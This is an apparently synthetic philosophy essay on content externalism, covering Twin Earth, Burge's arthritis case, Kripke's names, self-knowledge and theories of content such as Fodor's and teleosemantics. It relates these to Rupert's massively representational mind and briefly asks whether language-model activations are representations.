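# Content externalism and the massively representational mind, in humans and in machines

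## Representations, their contents and the massively representational mind

Content externalism is the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the person, such as their surroundings, their history with those surroundings, or the community whose words they use. It has been one of the main positions in the philosophy of mind since the 1970s, when Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge published the arguments that most of the discussion still starts from. The massively representational view is a newer proposal about the brain. In *Embodiment, Consciousness, and the Massively Representational Mind*, Robert Rupert (2011) argued that the brain holds an enormous number of representations, many of which stand for the same thing and many of which get their content from other representations. He reached the last claim by applying externalism within the brain. If a thought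 can be about a river because of the thinker's relation to rivers, then one brain state may be about something because of its relation to another brain state.

### What a representation is

Rupert explains the basic notion of representation with an example. At the grocery, a friend introduces a man to a stranger, Charlie. A week later the man passes Charlie in the square and says hello. Suppose some unit in the man's brain, such as a cluster of neurons, became active in a distinctive way at the introduction, and the same unit's renewed activity guided the greeting. The unit then represents Charlie. To explain the greeting, a psychologist has to mention the unit, Charlie, and the link between them formed at the grocery. Without the link, the unit's activity might explain why the man's lips moved, but not why he greeted someone he had met before.

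A *representation* is a state that stands for something and helps to explain behaviour by doing so. Its *content* is what it is about, in this case Charlie.

This is a fairly thin notion, as Rupert admits, though it is not the thinnest in use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels. At the loosest level, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. At the next level, the information must also bear on the system's goals or come in a form the system could use. At the strictest level, the system must actually use it. Charlie's unit belongs at the strictest level because its activity guides the greeting. Some philosophers would still require more. Rupert rejects the charge, which he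 associates with William Ramsey, that a state of this kind is merely a link in a causal chain. He replies that such states control behaviour flexibly, often at some distance from the immediate stimulus, and that the behaviour is often an intelligent way of dealing with the thing represented.

What a representation does in a person's mind depends on more than its content. Lois Lane has one representation of Superman and another of Clark Kent. Both stand for the same man, yet she behaves differently depending on which is active. In *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation*, Drayson uses this case to explain why psychologists need the notion of a *vehicle*, the state that carries a content. Psychologists tell vehicles apart by the properties that the system's own processes respond to. A *realizer* is the physical structure that makes up a vehicle, and one vehicle can have many interchangeable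 realizers. As a rough comparison, a vending machine responds to a coin's weight and diameter, so a shiny coin and a scratched one work equally well, although they are different pieces of metal.

Suppose that two clusters of neurons become active whenever the man sees Charlie. If every later process in the brain responds to them in the same way, they are two realizers of one vehicle. If one cluster feeds the processes that produce Charlie's name and the other feeds those that guide the man across the square to shake hands, they are two vehicles with the same content. Much of the argument over Rupert's view depends on this distinction.

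### Two meanings of "outside the head"

When philosophers say that something mental lies "outside the head", they may have either of two views in mind. Content externalism is a view about what fixes the content of a representation, such as what makes the unit about Charlie and not about someone who looks like him. The *extended mind* is the view that some vehicles of a person's mental states are located outside the body. Its standard example is Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook.

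The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* treats the two views as logically independent, and illustrates this with an example from Donald Davidson. A red patch counts as sunburn only if the sun's radiation caused it. An identical patch caused by a chemical would not be sunburn. The sunburn is on the skin, even though what makes it sunburn is millions of miles away.

The same goes for the man in the square. His unit is about Charlie because Charlie was the person at the grocery. If Charlie's identical twin had been standing there, the man's brain might have ended up in the same physical state, but the unit would have been about the twin. Something outside him settles the content, even though the vehicle is among his neurons. One can therefore hold that content depends on things outside the head and still locate the vehicle inside it.

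Rupert himself is close to being such a person. He suspects that the best theories of cognition will need only the externalist kind of content, but he is also a well-known critic of the extended mind. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) sets out the hypothesis in its literal form, on which bits of the environment are parts of a person's cognitive states, and argues against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among those who think the arguments for the extended mind establish only that thinking depends on outside structures and makes heavy use of them as tools.

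Philosophers dispute whether content externalism gives any reason to accept the extended mind. According to L'hote, in *From Content-Externalism to Vehicle-Externalism*, most philosophers believe that Putnam's and Burge's arguments lend the extended mind no support. They look for support instead in functionalism, the view that a state is the mental state it is because of the role it plays. L'hote disagrees. She grants that content externalism does not entail the extended mind, but points out that functionalism does not entail it either, so the lack of an entailment is a poor reason to prefer one source of support to the other. Her point is fair, but whether content depends on the world and whether its vehicle is in the world are still distinct questions, and an argument from the first claim to the second needs a further premise.

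### Rupert's four theses

Rupert's view combines four theses. The *number thesis* is that the brain holds far more basic representations than introspection or standard philosophical theories suggest. Rupert's target is the idea that a person has about as many basic representations as words in their vocabulary, and he thinks the true number is larger by orders of magnitude. He gives no figure, but for someone who knows 30,000 words, even two orders of magnitude would mean three million. The idea he rejects may seem natural to anyone who notices an inner voice while thinking, and philosophers in a long tradition going back to Gottlob Frege encourage it by reading the contents of beliefs off the sentences in which people report them. The thesis is restricted to *basic* representations because a person can combine a modest number of them into endlessly many compounds, as words combine into sentences,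 so the same claim about compounds would be true on almost any theory.

The *redundancy thesis* is that, for very many contents, a person has many vehicles with that content. "Redundant" here means only that the vehicles have the same content. Rupert's fourth thesis is that the extra vehicles are far from idle.

*Internal externalism* is the thesis that one vehicle can have another vehicle, or that vehicle's content, as its own content, through the same sort of relation that ties vehicles to the world. Rupert leaves open whether a vehicle is about the other vehicle itself, takes on its content (so that it is about Charlie because the other vehicle is), or does both. The thesis is externalist in the sense that the content comes from outside the *vehicle*, though it need not come from outside the body. Philosophers usually test for externalist content by imagining two people who are exactly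 alike inside the skin and asking whether their thoughts could still differ. Two such people would also share every relation between vehicles in their brains, so this test can miss the dependence that interests Rupert.

The last of the four, the *coordination thesis*, is that the joint action of redundant representations explains much of what people credit to attention and consciousness. When someone concentrates on a task, they make fewer errors and react faster. Rupert proposes that more vehicles with the same content are then contributing to the behaviour, perhaps by sending signals to a single brain area, which then responds more strongly. He offers this to explain the behaviour that accompanies attention and consciousness, not to define either of them.

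An obvious worry is that behaviour depends on more than the number of active representations with a given content. Twenty active representations of food will affect a hungry person differently if a representation of poison is also active. Rupert replies that his claim holds other things being equal, so with the single representation of poison held fixed, the chance that the person eats may still vary with the number of representations of food. He also suspects that when the thought of poison does stop a hungry person from eating, a great many vehicles with that content are active. He concedes that some cases may not fit this account and that content alone may explain them.

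The redundancy and coordination theses are the core of the view. The number thesis comes with them, since it is hard to see how a brain could have so much duplication without many representations. Rupert grants that internal externalism may seem optional, but he thinks it helps explain some important processes, such as how people see at a glance how many objects are in front of them. His case for the view as a whole rests on a pattern he finds in many separate lines of research, from touch to the control of movement, and he does not claim that any single experiment establishes it.

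One objection is conceptual and concerns what counts as a vehicle: what Rupert counts as many representations may be many realizers of one. Rupert replies that this would leave out how many units are active. "She is representing Charlie" is equally true of a person with one active unit for Charlie and of a person with twenty-five. If that difference makes the two people behave differently, psychologists have to count the units.

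Drayson finds this answer unstable. If the brain's processes treat the twenty-five units alike, the units are by definition realizers of a single vehicle. If the processes treat them differently, the units' different jobs explain the behaviour, and their number adds nothing to the explanation. So Rupert cannot claim both that the units are distinct vehicles and that their number explains the behaviour.

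The dilemma is serious, but Rupert could reply that two units might do different jobs in most of the brain and still send signals to one area where only their total matters. This is close to the arrangement he describes. Drayson could answer that the two are interchangeable again, at least for that area. The disagreement is then about whether to sort vehicles once for the whole brain or separately for each process, and neither author settles that.

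### Inside the brain only

Rupert wrote the 2011 paper against radical embodied cognition, a movement in cognitive science that rejects much of the standard picture of the mind because of the body's influence on thought. Experiments seem to show that posture, movement and emotional state affect how people think. Some authors have concluded that the mind is not a kind of computer, or that it contains no symbols detached from the senses, and a few deny that it uses representations at all. Rupert accepts the experiments but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that posture affects thought because the stimuli in these experiments activate representations of the body, or representations in the parts of the cortex that handle sensation and movement, and these act alongside many others. He describes his commitment to representations as something like an empirical bet, since he cannot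 see how anyone could read hundreds of articles and write a book about embodied cognition without them.

The argument was therefore about how much representation there is in the brain. The four theses leave open whether anything beyond the brain might belong to the same group of representations.

### How a language model works

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through the layers in order, and each layer revises them based on the surrounding text. Components called attention heads carry out much of this revision.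 For each token, a head gathers information from other tokens and weights it by relevance, so one head may track which noun a verb agrees with and another what "it" refers to. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats the process. In training, an algorithm improves these predictions by adjusting the weights over as many as trillions of words. Further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of answers turns the model into a chatbot. To find out what information the activations carry, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information, so researchers also try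 *ablation*, in which they switch off part of the network, or erase the information, and see what changes. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was relying on what the researchers removed.

Engineers call almost any such activation a "representation". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as a working term but warn against assuming that it applies in the philosopher's sense. An activation may correlate with many things at once, and the correlation does not single out one of them as its content. "Activation" is therefore the safer word until someone has shown that it represents something in particular. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and attribute too little to a model. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that, because engineers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens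 is all it does. Finding out what the trained network does internally takes experiments, because the training objective does not settle it.

Rupert's picture leaves two questions open. The first is whether representations outside the head can count towards a massively representational mind. Internal externalism requires only that content come from outside the vehicle, and Baker and colleagues allow that one could draw the boundary of a cognitive system to include the body or even parts of the environment. The entry for Charlie in the man's phone might then be another vehicle with Charlie as its content, or it might only aid the vehicles in his brain. The second question is what Rupert's theses imply about machines, since he offers them as a description of a mind and not as a test for having one. If a language model has a great many states with the same content, some of which get their content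 from others, that might be evidence that it has mental states, or it might show only that a system can have all this without them.

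## Twin Earth and arthritis: why content may depend on the world outside

If the man in the square had met Charlie's twin at the grocery, he would have been thinking of the twin. This is easy to accept because the thought is about a particular person, and he could hardly have it without some contact with that person. The well-known arguments for content externalism concern thoughts that seem to need no such contact, like the thought that water is wet or that one's joints ache from arthritis.

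### Oscar and his twin

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, attacked the assumption that a genuine psychological state never requires the existence of anything besides the person who is in it. He found this assumption in Descartes and in most philosophical psychology since. Pain seems to fit it, but jealousy does not, because a man can be jealous of his neighbour only if the neighbour exists. Putnam called states that fit the assumption *narrow* and the others *wide*.

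He then imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for one liquid. The stuff in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst like water and goes by the name "water" among the planet's English speakers, but it is not H2O. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and on Twin Earth lives his exact double, whom later writers call Toscar. They have the same feelings and the same words running through their heads. Putnam's argument then goes as follows:

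1. Oscar and Toscar are in the same narrow psychological state when they use the word "water".
2. Oscar's word is true of H2O and not of XYZ, while Toscar's is true of XYZ and not of H2O.
3. If a speaker's narrow state settled what a word is true of, two speakers in the same narrow state would have words that are true of the same things.
4. So a speaker's narrow state does not settle what a word is true of.

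This conclusion is weaker than Putnam's slogan that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". The slogan also requires the premise that words with the same meaning are true of the same things. One could reject that premise and say that "water" has one meaning on both planets but refers to whatever liquid is local, much as "here" refers to different places. Putnam resisted this in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*. He held that a dictionary-maker should count the difference between the liquids as a difference in meaning, although he himself would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", sometimes with a footnote about the chemistry. The weaker conclusion is enough for Rupert's purposes, since the content of a representation is what it is about.

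The second premise is the one most open to challenge, because "water" may have been true of both liquids in 1750, and chemists may have narrowed its meaning later. Putnam answers by describing how people introduce such words. Someone points at a glass and says that this is water. She assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what her community calls water, and if it turns out to be gin, she will take the remark back. Otherwise, she means the word to cover any sample of the same liquid. Finding out which samples qualify may take a century of chemistry, so a traveller in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been making a mistake that later chemists could correct. This is plausible, but it assumes that speakers in 1750 cared about what the liquid was, and not only about how it looked and tasted. A reader who thinks they cared only about its look and taste has no reason to accept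 the premise.

The first premise has a more mundane problem, which is that human bodies are mostly water, so Toscar cannot be a molecule-for-molecule copy of Oscar. Two of Putnam's other examples avoid this. In one, Twin Earth's pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and only a metallurgist can tell them from aluminium pans. In the other, which needs no second planet, Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly alike, yet his word "elm" is true of elms and not of beeches. In both examples, unlike that of water in 1750, some people in the community know the difference, and everyone else relies on them.

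### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, based an argument on this reliance. In his example, a patient correctly believes, among other things, that he has had arthritis for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

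Burge next supposes that the patient had lived the same life, up to the moment he reports his fear, in a community that used "arthritis" differently. His body, his pains and the words he hears and says are the same. The only difference is that doctors and informed laymen there also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define it that way.

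In the last step, Burge argues that this second patient does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh. Neither he nor anyone around him has a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see where he could have picked up the idea. His belief is about some broader group of ailments and may well be true, while the first patient's belief is false. The two patients are physically alike and have the same experiences, yet they believe different things.

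Twin Earth has different stuff in its lakes, but in Burge's case the diseases are the same and only other people's use of a word has changed. Burge also argues directly about beliefs, whereas Putnam had argued mainly about words. Burge's later paper *Other Bodies* extends the Twin Earth case to beliefs, so that Oscar believes that water is wet and Toscar, who has never come across water, believes something else. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his essays, *Foundations of Mind*, Burge thinks contents are in the head even though outside reality helps to settle which contents they are. Davidson's sunburn is similar, since it is on the skin even though it counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

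One can object that the first patient never had a belief about arthritis. Perhaps he had a private, broader concept and a mistaken belief about which word expresses it. He and his counterpart would then share their belief about the thigh and differ only in whether they were using the word correctly. But the patient's response to his doctor counts against this objection. If he had a private concept, the correction would have given him a reason to change his vocabulary but not his belief about his thigh, yet he changes that belief too. Burge's description would not fit a different patient who insisted that he was using the word in his own way.

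### How a name travels

Reliance on other speakers is especially clear with proper names. In his January 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that people often use a name to refer to someone without knowing a description that fits only that person. A man in the street may know only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something", and he still uses the name to talk about Feynman. Many philosophers at the time believed that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions the speaker connects with it, but this man's description fits thousands of people.

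In other cases the description fits the wrong person. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had done the work and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. The description would then fit Schmidt, but people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel and would have a false belief about him. Something like this has happened with Giuseppe Peano. Many people know him only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first.

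Changing the description to "the man whom most people credit with the proof" does not help. If everyone used the name that way, they would all be crediting the proof to whoever they credit with it, and nothing would determine which person the name refers to.

In Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby and use the name with their friends, who pass it on to others in a chain of speakers. Someone far along the chain refers to the person at its beginning, even if he knows almost nothing about that person and has forgotten where he heard the name. The actual chain determines whom he refers to, not his belief about it. Suppose a man learned the name "Cicero" from people who were talking about the Roman orator, but wrongly remembers getting it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. According to Kripke, the man still refers to the orator when he uses the name.

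A causal chain is not enough, because each new speaker must also intend to use the name for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If a man hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his use of the name is causally connected to the emperor but refers to the aardvark. Kripke suspected that a similar break in the chain explains why children who talk about Santa Claus are not talking about the historical saint from whom the name may come. He said he was offering a better picture, not a complete theory, and one case made him doubt whether his conditions were enough. In that case, a teacher tells a class that George Smith squared the circle, using the first name that comes to mind, which happens to be his neighbour's. It is unclear whether the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour.

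Intending to use a word as others do is a form of *deference*. Cappelen and Dever (2024) distinguish two kinds in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. A speaker can make deference part of what the word means, so that "arthritis" means "whatever doctors call arthritis". Deference can also help give the word its meaning without being part of that meaning, so that "arthritis" just means arthritis. Burge's argument needs the second kind, since the patient's beliefs are about a disease and not about what doctors say.

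### If people did not defer

Kripke granted that a speaker could privately decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem. If Schmidt proved it, this speaker would be referring to Schmidt. Kripke claimed only that most people do not use names this way.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that externalism is true of human languages only contingently, though philosophers often argue about it as if it were necessarily true or necessarily false of content. The classic arguments start from facts about particular speakers, who accept correction from experts and take a name to belong to the person at the start of the chain. Those arguments would fail in a community that ignored the history of its names and never deferred to anyone, and people could have behaved like that.

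This seems right for names and for words like "arthritis", but it does not make content internal. The two patients have the same readiness to defer, but they have different beliefs because they defer to different communities. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether such habits make externalism true of a language or are only evidence that it is.

It is harder to say how far the lesson extends to the inner representations that interest Rupert. A cluster of neurons can't choose whom to defer to. The man's unit came to be about Charlie at the grocery without his deciding anything, and it could have done so even if he had never learned Charlie's name. If its content depends only contingently on his surroundings, the reason must be something other than the habits of English speakers.

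### What the twins have in common

When Oscar and Toscar are thirsty, they both walk to the tap, fill a glass and drink. The same processes in their brains move the same muscles. Some philosophers conclude that psychology should ignore the difference between H2O and XYZ, since it makes no difference to what the twins do. On their view, psychology should be concerned with *narrow content*, which any two internally identical people must share, rather than *wide content*, which depends on the environment. Defenders of narrow content can accept everything Putnam said about the word "water". Egan observes in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that externalism has become the received view about meaning, but that Burge makes a further claim when he says the same thought experiments refute individualism in psychology. Individualism here means that people cannot differ psychologically without also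 differing in some internal respect describable without mentioning what their thoughts are about.

One reply is that the twins do the same thing only under some descriptions. Oscar gets a glass of water and Toscar does not. Likewise, a psychologist cannot explain the man's greeting in the square without mentioning Charlie. A defender of narrow content can answer that a single explanation should cover both twins, and that we can always specify the local liquid afterwards. Which explanation is better probably depends on what we are trying to explain.

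It is also hard to say what the narrow content of a thought is. The description "the clear liquid in the lakes" does not capture a content the twins share, because Oscar's lakes and Toscar's are different lakes. One proposal treats narrow content as a rule that gives a wide content for each environment, so that the twins' shared state is about H2O on Earth and about XYZ on Twin Earth. The rule is precise enough, but it is unclear whether either twin is thinking it. Putnam thought that psychologists had reason to restrict themselves to narrow states only if those states obeyed laws of their own. He took three centuries of failure in "mentalistic psychology" as strong evidence that they do not. That conclusion is too hasty if applied to modern research, much of which studies internal processes with some success.

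Rupert favours wide content, but he does not deny that connections among inner states matter. He would describe them as associative links between representations, while others might call them a second aspect of content, and he says the label does not matter to him. In his terms, Oscar and Toscar have the same vehicles, connected in the same way, but some of those vehicles have different contents. His view therefore keeps much of what defenders of narrow content want to keep, though he describes it differently.

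### Knowing one's own thoughts

People seem to know what they are thinking without checking anything. But if what Oscar is thinking depends partly on chemistry or on how other people use words, it is not obvious how he can know it just by reflecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* distinguishes two main arguments based on this worry.

The first is a story about "slow switching", which PhilPapers' *Externalism and slow switching* summarises. Someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth without his knowledge. On the day he arrives, his word "water" still refers to H2O. Externalists often say that after he has drunk XYZ and talked about it for long enough, the word and the thought behind it come to be about XYZ. Oscar could not notice this change, so it is hard to see how he could know which of the two thoughts he has.

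Burge answers that a thought about one's own thought contains the thought it is about. When Oscar judges that he is thinking that water is wet, he thinks that water is wet in making that judgement. Whatever gives the first thought its content gives the same content to the part of the judgement that repeats it, so the judgement cannot get the content wrong. Paul Boghossian objected that such a judgement is correct too easily to count as knowledge. Suppose Oscar has a thought about water today, is switched to Twin Earth tonight and forgets nothing. Years later, when his word "water" refers to XYZ, he cannot say what he was thinking today. Boghossian argued that if Oscar has forgotten nothing and does not know then what he was thinking today, he never knew it.

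Externalists have several answers. One is that people can know something without ruling out every far-fetched possibility. People know that their parents are in the room without ruling out perfect impostors, and as long as nobody is being moved between planets, Oscar need not rule out that he is thinking about XYZ. Another answer, from Parent (2015) in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, is that whether someone knows what she is thinking depends on the purpose for which she needs to know it. Oscar knows well enough to get a drink, but not well enough for a chemist's purpose. These answers seem good enough for everyday life. But according to *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he still thinks that nobody has explained how people can know their own minds if externalism is true.

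The second argument does not need a switch. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, claims that these three statements cannot all be true, where E is whatever fact about the outside world makes Oscar's thought a wide one:

1. Oscar can know, without investigating the world, that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. The statement that Oscar is thinking that water is wet conceptually implies E.
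3. Nobody can know E without investigating the world.

"Conceptually implies" means that Oscar could deduce E by logic, together with truths that he can know just by thinking. He could then learn something about his surroundings without investigating them, which is absurd. McKinsey distinguishes this from a weaker kind of dependence. Oscar could not have existed without his mother, so in a sense all his thoughts depend on her existence. But he cannot work out from his thoughts alone that she exists, so this dependence does not conflict with his knowing his own thoughts. McKinsey thinks that Burge makes externalism look harmless by relying on this weaker dependence. He argues that it cannot be what makes a thought wide, because then practically every psychological state, including pain, would count as wide.

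An externalist can question the second statement, because it is hard to say what E would be. E might be that water exists, but perhaps chemists on a dry planet could work out what H2O would be like and have thoughts about it. If E is only that Oscar has had some contact with water, with people who have, or with the right sort of theory, then Oscar can deduce much less, though still something about the world outside him. If Cappelen and Dever are right that externalism holds only because of how people use their words, Oscar would also need to know something about that use before he could make the deduction, and he may be able to learn some of it only by observing other people. McKinsey could reply that Oscar knows his own habits of deference by reflection. The argument is therefore a stronger challenge to externalists who claim to have established the link between thoughts and surroundings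 purely by thinking about concepts than to those who take the link to be partly an empirical discovery.

### What comparing twins can show

If two people who are the same inside have thoughts with different contents, something outside at least one of them helps determine those contents. Rupert points out that such a difference is sufficient for externalist content but not necessary. Internal externalism concerns relations between vehicles in one brain, which exact copies share, so those relations can't make the copies' thoughts differ in content.

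Rupert suspects that philosophers tend to overlook internal externalism because they attribute thoughts to whole persons. They say that John sees a bear, not that his visual cortex does. If a person automatically grasped the contents of everything in his own head, one part of the brain could hardly count as external to another. Rupert denies that people have such a grasp, and thinks introspection gives only limited access to the relations among inner states that fix their contents. If so, a version of the puzzle about self-knowledge also arises for contents fixed inside the head, since a person may know no more about the connections between his own neurons than Oscar knew about the chemistry of water in 1750.

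The thought experiments also do not show which relation fixes content. Oscar and Toscar differ in the liquid around them now, the liquid they have drunk since childhood and the community from which they learned the word. In slow-switching cases, the present liquid differs from the earlier one, but externalists who say that Oscar's thoughts change after the move do not say exactly when. Kripke's chains do not settle the matter either, because they start with someone who can already pick out a thing and name it, and continue through speakers who already intend to refer to the same thing. The unit in the man's brain has no intentions, and nobody introduced it as a name for Charlie, so if it is about Charlie, some more basic relation between the two must make it so.

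## The frog's fly detector: how an inner state comes to be about something

Philosophers who look for that more basic relation often start with an animal that has no words and no experts to defer to. When a fly goes past a frog, some state in the frog's visual system responds to it and makes the frog snap it up. If that state is about the fly, something other than the frog's or anyone else's intentions must make it so.

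### What the frog's eye responds to

For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. They faced each frog towards the inside of a grey metal hemisphere and moved small objects across it with a magnet on the outside. They found four groups of fibres and considered one the most remarkable. A fibre in this group responds when a small dark object enters its patch of the visual field, and keeps responding if the object stops there. It does not respond to a straight edge. When a dark square wider than the patch moved in, the fibre responded only if a corner entered first.

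Lettvin and colleagues also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog's eye, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the fibre again did not respond. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

A frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, and it will leap at any object of the right size that moves like an insect or a worm. In the example philosophers use, someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it. This simplifies the biology, because the researchers kept their frogs still on a cork platform and did not record a nerve fibre's activity and a snap together. For the argument, we can suppose that small, dark, moving things switch on a single inner state, which triggers the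 snap.

This state could be about at least three things. If it is about flies, the frog is wrong about the pellet, and also about any edible beetle it snaps at. If it is about food, the frog is wrong about the pellet but right about the beetle. If it is about small dark moving things, the frog is right every time, and is only unlucky that the pellet isn't food. The frog behaves the same way in all three cases.

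### Why it is not enough to be a cause

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. But pellets cause the frog's state too, so on this theory the state is about flies or pellets, and the frog can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in "flies or pellets". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other causes that a theory has to exclude, such as drugs, electrodes and the pattern of light on the retina.

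A theory of this kind also has to avoid assuming what it is meant to explain. A red octagon means "stop" because people agreed that it should. Content that depends on such agreements is *derived content*, and it can't be the only kind, since the people who made the agreement already had thoughts with content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that psychologists have done very well without a theory of where content comes from, but that some of their disputes depend on it, such as whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only keep track of their behaviour.

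### Dretske: what the state reliably indicates

Fred Dretske started from the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, he defined a state as carrying the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. In a pond where flies are the only small dark things that move, the frog's state carries the information that a fly is present. If small dark pellets also move there, the state carries only the information that something small, dark and moving is present.

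Information in this sense cannot be false. To allow for error, Dretske held that a state represents what it carried information about when the animal finished learning to use it. Suppose a teacher trains a child, in good light, until only dogs switch on a certain state. If a fox switches it on a week later, the child has mistaken the fox for a dog.

Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends. Even if there were, a fox on the last day of training would also have switched on the state, so the child could equally have learned to detect anything that is either a dog or a fox. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach her about dogs explains one mind's contents by another's. A further problem is that the frog had no learning period if it was born with its response to small moving things.

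A weaker definition requires only that the state make something more probable. But the frog's state makes flies, food and small dark moving things all more probable, so this definition doesn't determine which of them the state represents. Requiring near-certainty, however, fits badly with how some animals live. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, discusses Peter Godfrey-Smith's point that when food is scarce and mistakes do little harm, an animal does well to react to almost anything that might be food. Most of its reactions may then be mistakes, which is hard to explain if a state must be a near-certain sign of food to represent it.

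### Fodor: errors that depend on successes

Fodor proposed that the mistaken uses of a state depend on the correct ones. A fox can switch on a person's dog-state only because dogs can. If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped fooling her, dogs would still have it. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state means *dog* if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause the state;
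2. anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of which link came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food already did, but salivating does not mean *food*.

These conditions do not make the frog's state about flies. Flies trigger it because they are small, dark and moving. If all flies became large and white, they would no longer trigger it, but small dark moving things still would. If the frog stopped responding to small dark moving things, however, flies would no longer trigger the state either. The link with flies therefore depends on the link with small dark moving things, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, the state may instead be about the pattern on the retina, since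 small dark moving things affect it only through that pattern.

This last step may not apply to thoughts about dogs, because people recognise dogs by both sight and sound, and no single pattern is essential. But the links between these patterns and the state do not depend on the link between dogs and the state either. A certain doglike look would still switch on the state if real dogs changed their appearance. There is then no single link on which all the others depend, so the state has no content on Fodor's conditions.

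An electrode raises a similar problem, because in the right place it could presumably switch on almost any state in the brain, whether or not dogs could do so too. More fundamentally, it is hard to see why foxes should be able to cause an event in a person's neurons only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the state means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs, but Fodor could not use it, because it assumes the meaning he was trying to explain.

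### Teleosemantics: what the state is for

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, but it measures temperature because that is what the thermometer is for. *Teleosemantics*, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defend, applies this idea to the mind, with natural selection in place of the instrument-maker. Frogs that snapped when insects flew past ate better and left more offspring, which inherited the same wiring. Pellets contributed nothing to this, so when a pellet switches on the frog's inner state, the state fails to do what it is for, however often that happens.

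This makes the pellet an error only if the state's function is to respond to food. Fodor argued that selection doesn't settle that. In the pond where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were food, so selection would have favoured sensitivity to either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which rabbits that freeze at anything that looks like a dog survive just as well as rabbits that freeze at dogs. Millikan and Neander have replied that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not, so dogs explain why freezing helped. Nicholas Agar answered that the real explanation is that the dogs were predators of a certain sort.

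If Agar is right, flies are a poor candidate for the content of the frog's state, because a fly that wasn't nourishing would never have helped a frog. Food is a better candidate, at least if we start from what the snap achieves, but small dark moving things look better if we start from what the eye contributes, since a vet who examined a frog full of pellets might find nothing wrong with its eyes. Landau and Keren hold that a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it as well as on what produces it, which seems to favour food.

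Teleosemantics has more trouble with the man in the square. None of his ancestors met Charlie, and it is hard to believe that natural selection gave anyone a representation of skyscrapers. PhilPeople's *Robert D. Rupert* summarises a different objection, which Rupert makes to Millikan. He grants that she explains how referring to something could be among a representation's biological functions, but says she does not explain what the relation of referring is.

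### Shea: a correspondence put to use

Shea still appeals to functions but allows them to come from learning with feedback as well as from natural selection. The man's unit can therefore have a function that nothing in his ancestors' brains had. Shea also allows a state to carry information in two ways. It can correlate with something, as the frog's state does with small moving things, or it can be part of a structure that corresponds to something, as a map does.

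On a map of Toronto, the distances and directions between marks match those between streets. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses this example to show that a match is not enough for representation. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a walker doesn't use that information, so the map does not represent the ink. And someone who only mops up milk with the map is not using it to represent the city.

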